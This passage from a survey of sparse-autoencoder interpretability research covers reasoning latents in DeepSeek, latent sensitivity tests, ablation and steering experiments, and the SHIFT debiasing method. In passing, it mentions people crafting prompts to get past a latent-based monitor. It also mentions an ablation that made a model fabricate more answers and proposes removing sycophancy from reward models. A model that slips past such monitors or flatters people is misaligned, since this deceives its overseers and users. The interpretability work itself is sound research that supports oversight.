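| 13118 | "separately" and "individually" | packing fragile china | working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
| 14872 | "I need to" and "I should" | checking whether a car's tyres need air | sharing 17 sweets between two children |

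Latent 444 fails clearly in both directions. The editor text only describes what happened, while the subtraction still goes through the steps of a calculation. However, paraphrasing a text can easily remove its reasoning or add some by accident. The writer of the tyre text has to find the recommended pressure and work out which tyre looks low, which is a kind of practical reasoning. An earlier version of the paper listed deliberate planning among the things that count as reasoning. In one original text for latent 1123, the writer considers the current state of AI research before choosing an answer. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so the latent may have been correct not to activate.

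Gemini also gave the final verdicts on the latents, based partly on texts it had written. A fairer judge would decide only whether each text contained reasoning, without knowing which latent the text was for or how that latent had responded.

The earlier version of the paper reported that 59% to 94% of candidates responded to inserted words, and concluded that such latents mainly capture the language that goes with reasoning. The final version concludes more cautiously that a difference in activation between two collections of text does not by itself show that a latent represents reasoning, and it leaves open whether information about reasoning is spread over many latents. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion well, because many candidates clearly depend on wording even if some of the counterexamples are faulty.

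### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reach a more positive conclusion about the same DeepSeek model. They compared DeepSeek's long reasoning texts with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning texts and seemed to signal reasoning. They take words like these, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", to mark moments when the model hesitates, reconsiders or explores another approach.

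Their ReasonScore ranks latents by how much of their activity falls near the ten words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is latent *i*'s average activation in a window that runs from two tokens before each of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the latent responds to all of them equally and 0 if it responds to only one. A latent that responds equally to only two words has an $H_i$ of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its full value. The score therefore penalizes latents that detect a single word such as "wait".

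The researchers read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring latents out of 65,536. They judged that 46 of these latents showed uncertainty, exploration or reflection. While the model answered mathematics problems, they added the direction of each of the 46 to its activations at twice the latent's highest observed strength. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4.

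They tested the nine best, and one latent that shortened the answers, on three sets of problems. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. These are the results for three of the latents, with the majority answer from four attempts:

| Latent added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
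| none | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 tokens |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 tokens |

According to the paper's summary, steering raised performance by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Both figures are from MATH-500, but the gain comes from latent 4395 and the extra length from latent 16778. Latent 61104, which did best on AIME 2024, made the answers shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that latent's gain amounts to four problems. The gains on MATH-500 are probably too high, because the researchers used the same problems to choose the latents. Six of the seven latents in the published table beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, which is harder to dismiss, although an unlucky unsteered run would have made all six look better.

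Galichin and colleagues also looked for their latents in SAEs for the base Llama model, which had not been trained to reason at length. They counted a latent as present if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. None of the 46 was present in the base model's SAE. After they trained that SAE further on reasoning text, 4% were present. When they trained it on both reasoning text and the reasoning model's activations, between 51% and 60% were present, depending on the order of the two changes. This is some evidence that the latents are not simple word detectors, which could have formed in the base model's SAE once it was trained on reasoning text. But the reasoning model may just represent the same words in new directions. The researchers note that their threshold could miss latents whose directions had rotated.

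### Where the two papers disagree

Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but chose candidates by Cohen's *d* instead of ReasonScore. Of 100 candidates from this SAE, 77 responded to inserted words when the reasoning text was about mathematics, and 59 when it was about general questions. Gemini examined 40 of the others and rejected them all. Some of the 46 latents may be among these, but the paper reports no test of the 46 as a group. The experiments therefore do not contradict each other.

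The two papers disagree about what counts as evidence that a latent represents reasoning. Galichin and colleagues treat the ten words as signs of reasoning, and they cite the latent's readable firing pattern and the effect of steering it as support. Ma and colleagues want the latent to stay inactive when the words appear without reasoning, and to still fire when the reasoning is worded differently. They do not accept better scores under steering as proof, because earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by inserting the word "wait" where it would have stopped reasoning. Steering a latent that only made "wait" more likely could have the same effect.

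Their steering experiment doesn't resolve this question, because it used latents from a different model and a different ranking. When they steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate latents, the scores stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA Diamond.

ReasonScore measures activity around the ten words, so it cannot separate a latent's response to the words from its response to reasoning. The 46 latents still need a two-way test. Researchers could use the words in recipes and travel directions, and rewrite the model's self-corrections without them. A latent for reflection should fire on "That would make eleven sweets, and the bag only holds ten, so the count must be off," but not on "Perhaps add a little salt."

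### New texts that resemble the old ones

A latent may also miss a paraphrase for reasons that have nothing to do with a cue. Absorption, for example, leaves gaps in when a latent fires even if nobody changes the style of the text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such gaps with new texts that resemble a latent's own examples as closely as possible. Their procedure has four steps:

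1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest firings.
2. Show these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the model that the SAE belongs to.
4. Record the share of the new texts on which the latent fires, which the researchers call its sensitivity.

The prompt for GPT-4.1-mini doesn't include a description of the latent. In early trials, descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The test estimates recall for whatever the examples have in common.

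The researchers applied this test to 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But among the 1,347 whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per latent, some low results are due to chance. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still fire on half or fewer, but virtually none would fire on a fifth or fewer. So at least those 23 latents have clear meanings but fail to fire on many texts that fit them.

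The gaps could also arise because the generated texts imitate the examples badly. As a check, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. They rated all the texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related. By human standards, then, the latents failed to activate on texts that should have activated them.

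Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it fell with width in all seven SAE designs that the researchers tested. It rose with L0. Both trends match the earlier findings on absorption. However, the averages exclude many latents, including 79% of those in the widest SAEs. The researchers dropped latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the context was cut to ten tokens on either side. A latent for something like reasoning might well need more context.

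A latent that tracks only a proxy can still have high sensitivity, because the imitations keep the cue as well as the concept. A question-mark latent could get a perfect score. The living room latent would probably do well too, since its examples would lead GPT-4.1-mini to write more English sentences containing the phrase.

Close imitations would make a good control for the paraphrases of Ma and colleagues. If a latent fires on 95% of close imitations but 10% of paraphrases, the change of wording probably causes the difference. If it fires on only 30% of the imitations, much of its failure on paraphrases is ordinary low recall.

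### How many exceptions are too many?

The counterexamples show that a latent can fail but not how often, because Gemini looked for texts that would make it fail, and a determined search will find some for almost any latent. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed three of each kind to cause an error. If a latent responds correctly to 90% of these texts and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes at least three errors of each kind is still about 79%.

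The number of rounds the search took, which Ma and colleagues report for 153 latents, is more informative. For three quarters of them, the search needed at most two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A latent that was right 90% of the time would fail that quickly in only about one in 200 cases, so most of these latents must have been wrong much more than 10% of the time. Three latents reached the ten-round limit, and the evidence against latents like these is weaker.

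Even these error rates apply to texts that Gemini wrote to cause errors. They are weak evidence of precision on ordinary text, where an editor who marks every "topic" and "structure" in a paragraph may be rare. People trying to get their prompts past a monitor would be doing something closer to Gemini's search.

Researchers have not agreed on how many exceptions disqualify a latent. Ma and colleagues stop searching after three counterexamples of each kind, and they chose 5% and 50% of the highest activation as cut-offs. A latent that fires at 30% of its maximum on every paraphrase would produce no counterexamples under these rules, although it clearly responds less to the new wording. Reporting the full range of activations for each kind of text would avoid this problem.

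Running the same search on a latent that researchers already trust would provide a baseline. The latent for Arabic script, for example, would work well because the labels would not be in dispute. If Gemini needed many rounds to defeat that latent and only two to defeat a candidate for reasoning, the difference would be more informative than either count alone.

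## Testing whether the model uses the latent for the concept

A latent could fire on every self-correction, with or without the word "wait", and still play no part in how the model corrects itself. Researchers have to change the latent's activation while the model is running and measure the effect on the output, because reading the texts on which it fires can't show whether the model uses it.

### Ablation and steering

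In an ablation, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, subtract the latent's contribution from the activation vector, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. They then compare the output with that of an unedited run. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a general formula for such edits. For a single latent it is

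$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's activation on the token, $f_i'$ is the new value, and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. If $x$ is (3, 5), $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the latent's activation is 4, setting the activation to zero changes $x$ to (0.6, 1.8). Some researchers use the latent's average activation instead of zero, because a latent that is nearly always active may never be zero in a normal run of the model.

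The formula leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A cruder method replaces $x$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so if the output gets worse, the cause may be the SAE's errors rather than the missing latent.

Steering uses the same formula but sets $f_i'$ to a high value, often on text where the latent would not fire. The model then writes a continuation, and a judge checks whether it contains the concept and still makes sense.

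Both methods test whether the model uses the latent, and only indirectly test what the latent represents. If ablating a latent makes the model less likely to write "Rome", the latent contributes to that prediction, but it could do so by representing Italy, capital cities or Italian-looking spelling.

### When a latent fires and what it does

Successful steering is no evidence about whether a latent fires on unrelated text or misses cases of the concept. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector at a strength the researcher sets, so it doesn't use the encoder, which determines when the latent fires. Training links the encoder and the direction, because the direction has to help reconstruct the vectors on which the latent fires, but the direction doesn't fully determine when that happens. Suppose two latents had the same decoder direction, but one fired on Italy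 and the other on code. Adding the same amount of either direction would produce exactly the same text.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input latents, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output latents, which affect what it writes. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list.

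For the output score, they raise the latent strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

over the unedited run. The vocabulary is very large, so for a token near the top of the ranking the score is close to the gain in probability.

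A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the strength was so high that the model repeated "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for forms of "hair". When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

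Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle layers. Few latents scored high on both, and those often promoted words that commonly appear with their main word, such as "lenses" for a latent whose list begins with "contact".

A low score on either measure is weak evidence against a latent. A latent that fired only on Italian place names but promoted "pizza" could have an input score of zero, even though it would detect those names precisely. The "primary" latent's effect also makes sense because "school" is a likely word after "primary". The model seems to have continued as if it had just read "primary", and a score that counts only the tokens on the latent's own list can miss this effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026)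 makes the related point that a latent can contribute coherently without promoting the same tokens in every context.

The output score helps in choosing latents for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, removing latents with an output score below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement in their summary, but they are comparing with lower scores that AxBench's developers had reported for SAEs. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered latents, the gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

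### What an effect supports

The same experimental result can have several causes:

| Result | What it supports | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation harms only performance on the concept | The model uses the latent for this task | The latent is a proxy, and the model relies on the cue |
| Ablation changes nothing | The model does not depend on this latent here | Other latents carry the same information |
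| Ablation harms both the concept and code | The latent is polysemantic | The edit damages everything, or the latent tracks something common to both |
| Steering produces the concept | The decoder direction can bring the concept about | The edit acts through a route the model does not normally use |

Ablating one latent at a time can miss a latent that the model uses if another latent is redundant with it. Suppose the model answers "Rome" whenever its evidence for Italy exceeds 2, and two latents each contribute 3. Ablating either one leaves 3, so the answer stays the same and both latents seem unused. Ablating both together changes the answer.

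An edit can also have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss such a case, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. In a simplified version, the activation vector is (1, 1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, −1, 0) when it is absent. Later layers add the first entry to twice the third and answer "yes" if the total is positive. They ignore the second entry, and the third is always zero in unedited runs.

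Suppose an imperfect SAE has a latent whose encoder reads the second entry and whose decoder direction is (0, 1, 1). The latent predicts the concept perfectly. Adding its direction to (−1, −1, 0) gives (−1, 0, 1), which turns a "no" into a "yes". Subtracting the direction from (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 0, −1), which turns a "yes" into a "no". Steering and ablation both seem to confirm that the model uses the latent, but the model actually relies on the first entry. Editing the second and third entries separately would show that only the third changes the answer, and that entry doesn't predict the concept.

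If ablating a latent harms both Italian text and code, researchers need a control before they call the latent polysemantic. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening a refusal latent in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks, but so did strengthening an unrelated latent for philosophy. The damage therefore seems to come from strong steering in general, not from a second meaning of the refusal latent. A fair control is to edit other active latents by the same amount. Even if ablating the original latent does more damage than the control, that latent could still have only one meaning. A latent for quotation marks, for example, might matter to both dialogue and code.

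### Removing one concept and measuring damage to others

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured such damage in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used five datasets whose labels include parts of speech, news topics and emotions. For each label, they suppressed the associated units and recorded how far accuracy fell on that label and, on average, on the others. They did this for both latents and neurons (their term for single entries of the activation vector).

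One method sets the units with the highest average activation on the target label to zero. Another, which the researchers call APP, reduces each activation according to how typical it is of the target. If $p(f \mid c)$ is the density of activation $f$ on label $c$, the new activation is

$$f' = (1-\pi)\,f, \qquad \pi = \frac{p(f \mid c)}{\sum_m p(f \mid c_m)}$$

where the sum covers all the labels. Suppose one latent fires on four parts of speech. If an activation of 6 almost always means a noun, so that $\pi$ is 0.9, the method reduces it to 0.6 when removing nouns. If an activation of 2 is equally common on all four, $\pi$ is 0.25 and the activation falls only to 1.5. The method leaves activations alone if they are more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average.

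These are the results for parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93:

| Intervention | Fall in accuracy on the target | Average fall on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons set to zero | 0.710 | 0.594 |
| Latents set to zero | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Neurons reduced by APP | 0.276 | 0.051 |
| Latents reduced by APP | 0.581 | 0.278 |

Setting latents to zero was not selective. The identical falls suggest that the model could no longer label any part of speech. The result shows that the removed group was essential to all the labels, but not that each latent in it was polysemantic. The researchers chose latents by their activity on the target without requiring them to be less active elsewhere, so the group could include dense latents that fire on most words.

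APP was more selective, partly because it takes the other labels into account. In Gemma, it was more selective with latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting units to zero was more selective with latents in only 19. Many latents therefore seem to respond to several labels at different strengths, just as the latent for Arabic script also responded to other text.

Accuracy can also understate damage. On news topics, setting the same SAE's latents to zero lowered accuracy by 0.674 on the target topic and only 0.071 on the others. But the model's confidence fell by 0.434 on the target and 0.428 on the others, so it still labeled most of the other topics correctly, but with much less certainty.

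Fereidouni and colleagues made all these edits just before the model's output step, so the results show what that step depends on. An earlier layer might use its latents differently.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

If monosemantic latents were also the ones that controlled the output, SAEs with clearer latents should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs of about 16,000 latents each. They trained five designs at six levels of L0 on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model predicts a latent's firing from its description, and steering by the AxBench score.

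Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this correlation is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.298 therefore means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

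The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and had disappeared by an L0 of about 520. It was negative for one design, but that result could be chance because there were only 18 SAEs of each design.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to about zero. Some weakening was likely anyway, because selection removes many latents that steer poorly and so reduces the variation in steering scores.

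The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the clearer latents within one SAE steer better than the less clear ones. Its steering targets are also descriptions drawn from the texts on which the latents fire, so an output latent with a definite effect would score badly if its description covered only its input.

A latent's statistical link with a behaviour is also an imperfect guide. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents that scored highest on this link was not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's tended to work about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split one concept among several latents.

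### A good predictor without the expected effect

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for a latent that shows whether Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, recognizes the person or thing in a question. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814. A logistic regression on raw activations reached 0.887, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish that the regression was better.

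A model could use such a latent to decide whether to answer or admit ignorance. But steering with the latent didn't change how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. This counts against using the latent to control refusals, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the latent, because other latents may carry the same information.

Vicentino ablated 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of removing random sets of 200, but the ablation made the model invent more answers rather than judge its own knowledge better. When a language model checked the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none.

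The starting figure of 8% is odd for entities the model supposedly knows. The labels may reflect whether an entity is familiar, and a model can be familiar with a person without knowing the fact in the question. In that case the latent might detect familiarity well but knowledge poorly, which would also make it a poor control for refusals.

Vicentino's random sets showed that general damage did not explain the whole effect, but identifying the effect required reading the answers. In other studies, random controls have accounted for much of the apparent effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined latents that predict a model's errors on multiple-choice questions and steered them at one, two and four standard deviations. The effect on the model's preference between answers grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen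 active latents.

### Removing a cue that the model relies on

A large effect can also come from a latent that is unrelated to the intended concept. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession only 61.9% of the time, but matched their gender 87.4% of the time.

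The researchers introduced a method called SHIFT to correct this:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answers on the training data, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these latents and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

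Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents with large effects to be irrelevant to profession. Many of the 55 concerned gender, and they had large effects because the classifier relied on gender to predict profession. A researcher who took a large effect as proof of meaning would have mislabeled them as latents for nurses or professors.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced data. The last column is for whichever of the four groups did worst, such as male nurses:

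| Pythia-70M | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 random latents removed | 61.8% | 24.4% |
| 55 irrelevant latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias removed | 75.5% | 41.5% |

The neurons had an advantage because the researchers selected them using the balanced data, which SHIFT does not use. They still did worse than the latents, because the neurons most involved in the gender bias also helped to identify the profession. Removing them therefore weakened both signals, as one would expect of polysemantic units. The latents separated gender from profession much better.

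*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task was too easy to show that the method works in general. Ten of the 55 latents come from an SAE on the model's embeddings, which represent each token before the model uses any context, so these latents can respond only to individual tokens. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy in predicting the profession overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

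Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it required no SAE. A classifier trained on the edited text, using the model's layer 1, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy.

The reply shows that much of the classifier's dependence on the latents that SHIFT removed was on particular words, which anyone who knew about the bias could have deleted. It does not dispute the dependence itself. Marks says the finding makes him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, though he still defends the idea behind it. A harder test would need a cue that no list of words captures. The reply suggests trying to remove sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, from the models that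 score answers during training.
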